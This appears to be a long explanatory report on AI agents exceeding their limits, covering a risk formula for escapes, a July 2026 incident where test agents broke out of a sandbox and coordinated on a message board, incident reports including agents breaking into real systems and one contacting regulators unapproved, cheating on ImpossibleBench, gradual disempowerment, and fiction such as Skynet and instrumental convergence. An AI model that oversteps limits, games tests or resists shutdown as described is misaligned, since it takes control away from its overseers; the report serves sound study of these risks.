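Giving up helps much less over short runs. If an owner will accept no more than a 5% chance of escape, the agents in the first two rows can each have only five attempts. A strict cap provides nearly all the protection over so few attempts.

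Bouke further splits e into the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds multiplied by the chance that the surrounding system lets it succeed. If an agent tries one time in ten and the barrier fails one time in ten, e is 0.01. In one experiment that Bouke cites, an agent tried forbidden actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the barriers stopped it in about half of the runs in which it tried. Counting only the successes would have missed those runs.

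OpenAI's figures fit the model's prediction about impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with unsolvable tasks presumably also made many more attempts, so the figure can't show how much of the difference comes from risk per attempt.

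The formula assumes that an agent is equally likely to try a forbidden method on every attempt, which is convenient but doubtful. OpenAI found that agents turned to forbidden methods more often the longer they worked. Almost none joined the message board at the three lowest reasoning settings, compared with about 7% at the highest. Having more attempts would explain part of that rise. But an agent that has run out of permitted ideas may also become more likely to try a forbidden one on each attempt, in which case the formula would understate the danger of long runs.

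### Twenty-two incidents

Bouke also collected 22 public reports, from January 2025 to September 2026, in which an agent exceeded its limits or tried to. One came from ordinary use and the rest from tests and training. In 20 of them the agent had a real effect outside its limits, and 19 involved an open route to the internet from an environment its operators believed was closed.

Six of the reports describe tasks that the agent could not have completed within its limits, and nine don't give enough information to tell. In 13 reports the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five contain no information about whether it stopped.

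The remaining four cases are more varied. Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times during a test, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. A research model from Anthropic also stopped when it recognised this, after it had already got in. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but an error in the test's set-up made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. In the fourth case, also a test, a Claude model contacted regulators and the press without its operator's approval. Bouke counts this as going out of bounds for that reason, though some people might welcome it.

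Anyone who saw only the outcome of the failed abort would have concluded that the model refused to stop. Engineers could have prevented the failure by testing the stop command beforehand, as they would test a brake.

These reports can't show how often agents escape, because companies write them after something has gone wrong. They describe the attempt that succeeded and rarely mention how many earlier attempts the barriers blocked. Classifying the reports also takes judgement. When a second reader checked whether each task had been possible, the two readers agreed only 55% of the time. They disagreed mostly because one inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown".

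Controlled tests could fill these gaps but so far haven't. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, only 26 fully counted a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 79 didn't distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed. None published everything needed to estimate s, g and e. A test that reports only a failure rate gives the same score to an agent that asked for help and one that kept trying until it ran out of time.

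### Letting the agent give up

The best evidence that people can make agents stop comes from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks in which the written instructions contradict the tests that check the result, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When the researchers let it flag a task for a person to review, the rate fell to 9%.

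That is a large effect for an easy change, but Bouke points out two possible explanations. The model may have cheated less because it flagged the task and stopped, which would be a rise in g. Or merely having the option may have made it less inclined to cheat in the first place. The researchers did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so the published figures can't distinguish the two.

If the benefit comes from flagging, it depends on somebody answering the flags carefully, but if the option makes the agent more honest in general, it may be worth offering even when nobody is on duty. Either way, 9% is a lot for a company running thousands of agents.

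An option like this might have helped in July. The agents' remarks about having no user to notify suggest that they saw no obvious way to report a problem. But they also did not look for one, so a reporting button alone might not have been enough, particularly once hundreds of other agents were urging them on.

### A warning, or bad security

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations, published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel considers the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might come, and it makes no recommendations. But it cautions that stopping these agents doesn't prove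 people will be able to stop more capable ones.

Marius Horatau, a security engineer, disagrees with this emphasis in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) and calls the incident a major failure of security operations. OpenAI put agents trained to find weaknesses into an environment it had not built to hold hostile code, and gave all of them access to one shared service connected to the outside. Engineers have known for decades that such environments leak, so they assume the first barrier will fail and add further barriers and alarms.

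Horatau's account explains how the agents got out, how they found one another and why people took so long to act. It also fits Bouke's finding that 19 of 22 incidents involved an open route to the internet. But it doesn't explain why the agents tried to leave. If OpenAI had run ordinary test software behind the same weak barriers, the software would have failed its impossible tasks and stopped, and the weakness would have gone unnoticed.

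According to the panel, the agents carried on past their limits because training had rewarded persistence and, at times, cheating, so they treated a limit as one more obstacle. This explains less well why the damage was so extensive, because the same agents would have achieved very little behind sound barriers.

In Bouke's terms, the panel is mostly concerned with how often agents try to pass their limits, and Horatau with how often the barriers fail. The risk is the product of the two, so it makes little sense to ask which caused more of it. *The Missing Boundary*, an experiment Bouke cites, supports this. Agents lost control in 55% of runs when their instructions about limits had been weakened and a way past the limits was available. When either condition was absent, they lost control in at most about 9% of runs.

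One reason for a company to improve barriers first is that engineers already know a good deal about building them, while nobody can yet train a model that reliably respects every limit. But Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat. One reason to agree is the number of agents. Suppose better barriers cut each agent's chance of escaping during a test to 1 in 10,000. If a company runs 20,000 agents and their escapes are independent, there is still an 86% chance that at least one gets out, and in July a single agent's discovery let hundreds of others follow.

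## How people could come to be ruled by machines they chose to use

OpenAI could stop its research model in July 2026 with little disruption to anyone else, because the public had never used it. Switching off the computers that process a country's payments would be far harder. Shops would struggle to sell food and employers to pay wages, even though the computers would do nothing to prevent the shutdown.

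People who fear being mastered by machines may mean that they are too slow to direct a machine, as ESA's engineers were with Schiaparelli. They may mean that the machine resists them, as in many films and, on a small scale, when AI agents act against their instructions. Or they may mean that they depend on it too much to switch it off. This dependence can develop while every machine works properly and does what its owner asks.

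One rough measure of dependence is how much harm people will tolerate before they stop using something. Suppose a city would lose £10,000 a day by switching off its automatic traffic control. It has a reason to switch the system off once faults cost more than £10,000 a day. Ten years later, the city has dismissed its traffic officers, and switching off would cost £1 million a day. Although the off switch works as well as it did before, the city will now tolerate faults that cost a hundred times as much.

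### Samuel Butler's warning

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, described this kind of mastery in June 1863 in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press. The letter, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied evolution to machines less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

Butler observed that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He expected that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. People would live comfortably, because the machines would need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. He thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state".

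In the process Butler described, machines come to rule people without rebelling. People build a better machine because it is useful, and then more people spend their working lives looking after it. "Day by day, however, the machines are gaining ground upon us," he wrote. Each step benefits whoever takes it, so stopping never looks sensible.

Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had begun. He was at least partly joking, since he also looks forward in the letter to "a fertile union between two steam engines". But he developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about an imaginary country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The scholar who persuaded them had warned that people would die out in six weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge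 of how to make more. Another scholar disagrees and regards machines as extra limbs, with a spade, for example, serving as a longer arm.

Butler's test for servitude, that people can't give up their machines, is too easy to meet. People can't give up farming either, but few would conclude that wheat rules them. Dependence starts to look like rule when people also arrange their lives around what a machine needs and have less and less say in what it does.

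According to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*, the US Air Force needed an average of 68 people for each Predator drone, most of them to analyse the data it collected. These people were tending a machine, much as Butler imagined, but they still decided what mattered in the footage. The Pentagon then began looking into sensors that would pick out the important minutes automatically, which would free people from dull work but also let a machine decide what they see.

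### The clever slave

Wiener, who took Butler's forecast seriously, compared the problem to slavery. Owners want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them and also completely obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be fully both. He supposed that in ancient times a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his owner's actions.

Wiener didn't explain how the slave would manage this, but the obvious way is by giving advice. Suppose the Roman wants to sell one of his ten farms. The slave, who keeps the accounts, recommends two. The Roman chooses freely between them and the slave carries out the order, but the slave has made most of the decision by ruling out the other eight. A mayor who asks a program for the two best sites for a school is in a similar position.

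The comparison is imperfect because the slave had interests of his own, and the program may have none. In that case, whoever chose its criteria has more influence than the mayor. The mayor can still get a second opinion, as long as the city employs someone who knows how to judge a site. The city is less likely to have such a person the longer the program does the work, since people lose skills they don't use.

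The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined a slower change in his book *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that people reshape much of their lives to provide the conditions a technology needs to work, even though machines have no wills of their own. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel stations and traffic laws. Once people have provided these, they build homes and shops a long drive apart, and someone without a car finds it hard to buy groceries.

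People may also change what they want to suit the tools they have, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". A school that buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests may begin to teach mainly what such tests can measure. The teachers would still control the machine, but it would have changed their goals.

Giving up a technology is hard because people also have to replace everything they arranged around it, which Butler left out. Winner suggested that people take some technologies apart, or do without them for a while, to learn how much they depend on them. A hospital could do this by working from paper records for one planned day a year. It would find out which tasks its staff could no longer do on paper, at a time when it could switch the computers back on.

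### Two companies that drop their checks

Sometimes people foresee that they will become dependent on a machine and accept it anyway, because a competitor will benefit if they don't. Imagine two delivery companies that use AI to plan their routes and load their lorries. Each employs people to check the plans and makes a profit of £10 million a year.

If only one company drops its checks, it delivers faster and takes £6 million a year in profit from its rival. But it also has accidents that the checkers would have prevented, which cost it £3 million a year on average. The table shows one company's yearly profit.

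| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its checks | £10 million | £4 million |
| Company drops its checks | £13 million | £7 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns £3 million more by dropping its checks. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop them. Neither is then faster than the other, so no customers switch, but both have the accidents, and each earns £7 million instead of £10 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

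The example assumes that the companies choose once, separately, and care only about profit. It also assumes that they estimate the accidents correctly and that the checkers' wages are too small to matter. If the wages were large, dropping the checks might leave both companies better off, in which case there would be no dilemma.

The result changes if the accidents cost more than the extra customers are worth. If they cost £8 million a year, a company that drops its checks while its rival keeps them earns £8 million instead of £10 million, and one that drops them after its rival has earns £2 million instead of £4 million. Both companies then keep their checks without any agreement or law.

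However, this works only if the company pays for the harm it causes. If the accidents do £8 million of damage but strangers bear £5 million of it, the company loses only £3 million, as in the first table. Similarly, a disaster that does £80 million of damage once every ten years costs an average of £8 million a year, but a company that can pay only £30 million before it goes bankrupt may count it as £3 million a year. A law that made both companies insure against the full damage would give them a reason to keep the checks.

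Going back to human checking also gets harder with time. Once the checkers have found other jobs, a company that changes its mind has to recruit and train new ones while its faster rival takes its customers.

### Handing over too early

In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost contact with its operators and flew towards Washington for half an hour before they regained control. One headline writer joked that the drone had resisted "its human oppressors". When Popular Science asked Werner Dahm, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, what could go wrong with such machines, he said that a revolt was "not how things fail".

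Dahm feared that militaries would hand over important functions that only people had performed, and discover ten years later that the machines were not good enough. This is in some ways more troubling than Butler's worry about machines that do their work superbly, because people could end up depending on a machine that works badly.

Suppose an air force has 1,000 navigators and stops training new ones when it buys an automatic system. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year, about 350 are left after ten years, most of them out of practice. If the system then proves unreliable in wartime, commanders can switch it off, but they have few people to replace it, so they may keep using a machine they no longer trust.

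David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people and robots work together, thinks that people can give up control in particular cases if they keep a reliable way to take it back. Keeping one is expensive. The air force would have to go on paying and training navigators it hardly ever needed, and they would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over economies, governments and culture even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power.

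They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, which gives even those who never vote some influence. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, and people lose their leverage, since a strike, for example, achieves little if nobody needs the strikers.

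Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines would need people, as people needed horses. But once tractors and lorries could do the work, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. People start from a much stronger position than horses did, because they have votes and property.

Kulveit and colleagues take their evidence from countries that live mainly on oil, where governments need less tax from their citizens and often answer to them less. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests good institutions can survive when a government loses one incentive to answer to its citizens, though Norway still needs its people for almost everything else.

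Competition drives the change. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make decisions more quickly, and a country may fear losing a war or falling behind in trade for the same reason. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which makes relying on AI more necessary later. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures spread from one part of society to another. For instance, companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it.

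Some remedies could make people more dependent. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now rely on the government for their living, while the government no longer relies on their work or taxes. A future government could cut the payments with little harm to itself.

The change might not feel like a loss. If an economy grew tenfold and people's share of it fell from all of it to a fifth, they would be twice as rich as before but would direct only a fifth of its resources. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worst case they describe, people can't afford food, land or energy in an economy where they are no longer of much use, and live like "cattle in an industrial farm".

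*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring how many important decisions companies leave to AI, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI income. It also suggests giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. But any limit that requires people to give up profit or power also gives them a reason to evade it, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment. A sympathetic reviewer, writing in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doesn't know of a good one either and calls all the known options horrible.

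The economic incentives in this account are easy to observe. The claim that people would lose control worldwide and permanently has much less support, because it depends on every country giving up control and none regaining it.

### Would everyone lose power?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone will lose power to AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If it did earn money, governments could tax it. He therefore expects power to end up with a few very rich or powerful people. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't share human aims, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that does share them.

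Davidson also doubts that competition would trap the leaders of countries and companies. There are only a few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who breaks an agreement. In the delivery example, a company that drops its checks gains £3 million in the first year. If its rival then does the same, the company earns £3 million a year less than it did at the start, and from the third year it has lost overall. Fear of this could stop both companies from dropping their checks, provided each can see whether the other still has its own. Davidson grants that countries might find this hard to verify, because they would not let each other inspect their AI closely.

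Kulveit replied that formally owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, but unlike his medieval predecessors, the king has almost no say in how much they collect or where it goes. Another participant objected that kings did not lose power by accident. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

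Davidson makes the stronger case about the people at the top, who have good advisers and every reason to protect themselves, but his argument is much less reassuring for everyone else. A person who loses their savings today can usually still earn a wage. In a world without paid work, they would depend entirely on the machines' owners, or on a government those owners could influence.

He also objects that handing over decisions could be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that reliably acted in their interests might decide better. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

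### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions said some employees believed this would happen, and in many cases should. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often spoken in favour of human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

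Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

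Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. His reply, which Mills (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, distinguished between AI that governs people and AI that does a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes government by AI but thinks automating whole tasks will often save lives.

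He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

The report had quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The delivery companies drop their checks for much the same reason. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted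 that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

The two sides' stated positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Both want people to keep control of society, sell products that take over more and more work, and have a commercial interest in how the public sees them. It is hard to tell from these statements what any of the companies would do differently.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but enough tasks together can make up much of governing. If AI drafts a country's laws, assesses its taxes and advises its ministers, it does much of the government's work, even if nobody voted to let AI govern. Amodei accepts some limits on tasks too. He would consider slowing or stopping automation that causes severe job losses, and he wants people to supervise AI that helps develop more powerful AI.

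Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has said that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors". Butler made a similar comparison 163 years earlier.

### Choices that people have reversed

Talk of machines ruling people can obscure who makes the decisions. In Butler's time, mill owners chose to buy looms, and a worker who couldn't afford to refuse to use them usually depended more on the owner than on the loom. Similarly, an executive who says that competition leaves no choice may be under real pressure, but he is still making a choice, and he may also be lobbying against the law that would relieve that pressure.

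Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* on similar grounds. He thinks it treats people as onlookers, and he draws on the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks the paper considers the pressures that speed the process up but not those that would slow it down. People who lose work or status tend to organise, as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because their laws and institutions differ.

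This is a good answer to the claim that the outcome is inevitable, but resistance can fail. Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He grants that their direct impact was short-lived. He also describes how early choices, such as the width of railway tracks, become very expensive to change, so later generations have to live with what earlier people chose.

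Cases where people withdrew a machine can help test how binding the choice to use it was. In 2007 the US Army sent armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq and quickly pulled them from action. A story had spread that one had aimed at friendly forces. The manufacturer confirmed several malfunctions but insisted that nobody had been in danger. This is too easy a test, because there were only a few robots, soldiers steered them by remote control and the army had never depended on them.

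By 2006 almost all voters in the Netherlands used voting machines, and many towns had used them since the 1990s. That October, campaigners showed on television that someone with brief access to a machine could replace its software and change the count. Tests also showed that a radio receiver could pick up signals that revealed how people voted. In 2008 the government went back to paper ballots, and officials have counted votes by hand since then.

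The Netherlands gave up an automated voting system after years of relying on it, and its elections went on. People still knew how to count paper ballots, so nobody had to invent a replacement, and the main drawback was that counters worked later into the night. Counting more slowly also didn't put the country at a disadvantage to its neighbours. By contrast, a bank that went back to paper would lose its customers within weeks, and an army that gave up its automatic missile defences might lose a war.

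## What fiction says about machines out of control

Films, rather than Butler or Wiener, probably introduced most people to the idea that machines might come to rule their makers. A film can't show that its events will happen, but its plot usually includes a claim about how people lose control. Somebody builds a machine for a purpose, something goes wrong, and for some reason nobody can stop it. We can compare those claims with real failures.

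### Clay, flesh and robots

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words. In a short version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the maker writes *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on the golem's forehead and uses it as a servant. The golem grows every day, so he eventually has to turn it back into clay by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". One man waits until he can no longer reach its forehead. He tells the golem to take off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and kills him.

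The off switch in this story works, but the man dies because he puts off using it and doesn't think about what something so heavy will do when it stops. In a later legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem to protect the city's Jews, and it runs wild when he forgets to deactivate it for the Sabbath. In other versions, a golem keeps fetching water until it floods the house, like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

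In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the creation that gets out of control is a living creature rather than a machine. Victor Frankenstein, a student, assembles it from parts of dead bodies. When it opens its eyes, he is horrified and runs away, so he never gives it any instructions. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family. After everyone it approaches has rejected it, it begins to kill people close to Victor. It is stronger and faster than any man, and nobody else can take precautions because Victor keeps its existence secret, even while a court condemns an innocent servant for its first murder. The manufacturer of the gun at Lohatla reportedly made a similar mistake by never telling South Africa about an earlier pin failure abroad.

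The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, or forced labour, in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh. A factory sells them all over the world, and governments buy them as soldiers. Robots soon do almost all the work, and people stop having children. Then a scientist at the factory makes some robots more like people, and the robots revolt. By then people have no other workers or soldiers to turn to, and the robots kill everyone except one man.

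The factory's director, Domin, comes to think he was wrong to make all the robots alike, because this let them unite. He plans to build a different kind in each country, each with its own language, so that they will hate one another, but the revolt reaches the factory first. His motive is ugly, but engineers reason similarly when they install different software on a backup computer so that one flaw can't disable both.

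### Computers in command

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports that part of the antenna is about to fail. The two astronauts on duty, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, fetch the part and find nothing wrong with it, and a computer of the same model on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. The astronauts therefore have evidence from outside the machine that it is wrong, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked.

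In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the astronauts Bowman and Poole suspect that HAL, the ship's computer, has made an error. They agree to disconnect it, talking where it can't hear them, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole and three sleeping crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. The astronauts' suspicion doesn't save the crew, because HAL also controls the doors and the life support. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units by hand. The film doesn't explain HAL's error. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Stanley Kubrick, attributes it in the accompanying novel to a conflict between HAL's orders to report accurately and to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole.

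In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a machine does what its makers asked, with results they did not want. The United States hands its nuclear weapons to a supercomputer, Colossus, which discovers a similar Soviet machine and joins it in taking over the world. According to Mark Wolverton's account in Undark, a science magazine, it destroys a Soviet oil complex and an American missile base to enforce its rule. It announces, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," and it achieves that object. Its designer, Charles Forbin, had sealed it inside a mountain so that no enemy could switch it off, and as a result he can't switch it off himself.

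*WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which 22% of American missile crews fail to turn their launch keys. Officials decide that people are too unreliable and connect the missiles to a computer that simulates nuclear wars to find the best strategy. A teenager breaks into it, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer doesn't distinguish the game from a real war. It fills the screens at the command centre with a Soviet attack that isn't happening, then starts working out the codes to launch the missiles itself.

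In the film *WarGames*, the staff dare not unplug the military computer because the missile silos are set to launch if it goes silent, on the assumption that an attack has destroyed the command centre. This is the opposite of the safety pedal on a train, which stops the train when the driver lets go. The computer gives up trying to launch the missiles only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that some games have no winner.

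### Skynet

Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, is the usual shorthand for a machine that turns on its makers. A few lines of dialogue in the films explain how people lost control of it. These lines are more interesting than the killer robots it sends back in time, which audiences mostly remember.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says that the military had trusted a new network of defence computers to run everything. The network came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

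In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a company called Cyberdyne becomes the main supplier of computers to the American military. Its computers fly uncrewed stealth bombers with a perfect record. Lawmakers then fund Skynet, which takes over decisions about strategic defence from people. It goes into service on 4 August 1997 and learns very fast. On 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by launching nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies in the United States, and three billion people die in the war.

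The officials' first mistake is a common one. They take safe flights as evidence that a computer should decide when to fire nuclear missiles, but safe flying is very weak evidence for that. The US Army became overconfident in Patriot in a similar way after the 1991 war.

Skynet's operators notice the problem quickly and try to switch it off, but only after connecting it to the missiles. If they had tried while it controlled nothing, its resistance would have done little harm. An earlier test would not be a complete safeguard, though, because a machine that can predict how Russia will respond to an attack might also predict that it should behave well during a test.

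A machine like Skynet, in the Terminator films, could resist being switched off without hating anyone. A machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, since machines with very different goals would share the same reason. The machine doesn't need to be self-aware either, although the films treat self-awareness as the turning point. A program could calculate that a shutdown would stop it from finishing a task without being aware of anything. But whether a machine acts on its reason to resist depends on what else its makers have trained it to do and on what it is able to do.

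Later films change the story. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), a computer virus cripples military networks, and the Pentagon presses a reluctant general to let Skynet deal with it. The virus turns out to be Skynet's own work, and because Skynet is software spread over a huge number of computers, there is no central machine to destroy. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet from ever existing, but somebody else builds a similar machine for cyberwarfare, because the reasons for wanting one remain.

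The Terminator films also contain an argument for autonomous weapons. In the second film, a captured and reprogrammed robot protects a boy, obeys his order not to kill, and shoots precisely enough to drive off a crowd of police without killing any of them. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, cite this "Good Terminator" as a reason not to treat such films as simple warnings. Arkin similarly hopes for machines that spare civilians.

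### Asimov's rules

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, was tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers. He called the fear behind such plots the "Frankenstein complex". In his stories the public suspects that robots will replace or dominate people, although every robot has three laws built into it. A robot may not harm a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

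Asimov thought the fear of revolt was mostly unreasonable, but he got many of his plots from rules that misfire. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The robot was expensive, so its makers strengthened its instinct to protect itself, and the selenium is near a source of danger. The robot approaches to obey the order, retreats from the danger, and ends up running in circles.

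Asimov gives no figures, but invented ones can show why the robot gets stuck. If the order pulls with a strength of 3, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 30 divided by the distance in metres, the two balance at 10 metres, and the robot circles at that distance. An order twice as urgent would only move the circle in to 5 metres. One of the men finally frees the robot by putting himself in danger, which triggers the first law.

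"Little Lost Robot" (1947) starts with people weakening a safeguard because it gets in their way. Robots keep dragging workers out of radiation too mild to harm them in a short time, so the managers secretly order some robots without the part of the first law that forbids letting people come to harm through inaction. An angry worker then tells one of these robots to go and lose itself, and it hides among 62 identical-looking robots. Uber's engineers built a one-second delay into their test car for a reason comparable to the managers'.

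### Four ways to lose control

The plots fall roughly into four kinds, although some stories belong to more than one.

| What goes wrong | Stories | Closest recorded failure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine obeys too literally | *Colossus*, "Little Lost Robot", some golem legends | Schiaparelli ran its landing program after calculating that it was underground | The lander had no power over anyone |
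| The machine makes an error | *WarGames*, HAL's false report | In 1979, American warning computers treated training data as a Soviet attack | People checked the warning before launching anything |
| The machine protects itself | HAL's murders, Skynet | OpenAI's agents passed their limits in July 2026 | The agents showed little sign of trying to keep themselves running |
| The machine rebels | *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.* | None in this report's cases | The machines in those cases had no grievance against people |

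The first two kinds closely resemble real events, and the event that resembles *WarGames* happened four years before the film. The resemblance is much looser for self-preservation, because the agents of 2026 exceeded their limits to complete tasks.

The writers were right about why people hand over control. In *WarGames* officials do so because a computer won't hesitate, and in *Terminator 3* because a threat is spreading faster than people can respond. Real officials also value speed. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, an opinion piece by Tamlyn Hunt, quotes a Pentagon official who in 2023 wanted AI because "it improves our decision advantage". Hunt contrasts this with advice from former senator Sam Nunn and others to give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told Hunt that a government might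 also give an AI control of its nuclear weapons if it feared enemy disinformation and thought the AI would be harder to fool. Harris considered this less likely than handing over conventional weapons.

Fiction writers also foresaw that the off switch might fail. But real attempts to stop a machine have mostly failed for more ordinary reasons than in stories. Knight Capital had no rule for when to disconnect, and an error in a test's set-up kept a Claude model from stopping itself when it tried.

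The hatred that machines feel for people in fiction is mostly invented, at least so far. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought that advanced AI could be very dangerous, said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He compared people to ants on a site that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, even though the engineers don't hate ants. Films also give machines humanlike bodies so that the heroes have something to fight. A computer that controls nuclear missiles would have little need for metal skeletons with rifles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of distortion "good-story bias", a tendency to take a future more seriously because it would make a good plot.

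*Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026) compares the dangers in fiction about uncontrolled machines with those of known weapons, and finds that today's autonomous weapons are too limited to threaten humanity by themselves. According to the paper, the danger will probably grow if militaries build weapons that can plan strategy, work together in large networks and depend less on human oversight. Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, has all three abilities, but the Harpy, a real weapon that seeks out and attacks radars, has hardly any of them.

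### Do the stories change people's minds?

Scharre has wondered how the debate about autonomous weapons would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Both sides assume that the films matter. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots" to attract attention, and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of frightening people with science fiction.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the assumption that science fiction shapes people's views on autonomous weapons. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, half said which science fiction films and series they had seen before they answered questions about autonomous weapons, and the other half did so afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots". They report in Good Authority, a political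 science site, that neither the term nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference to people's views overall.

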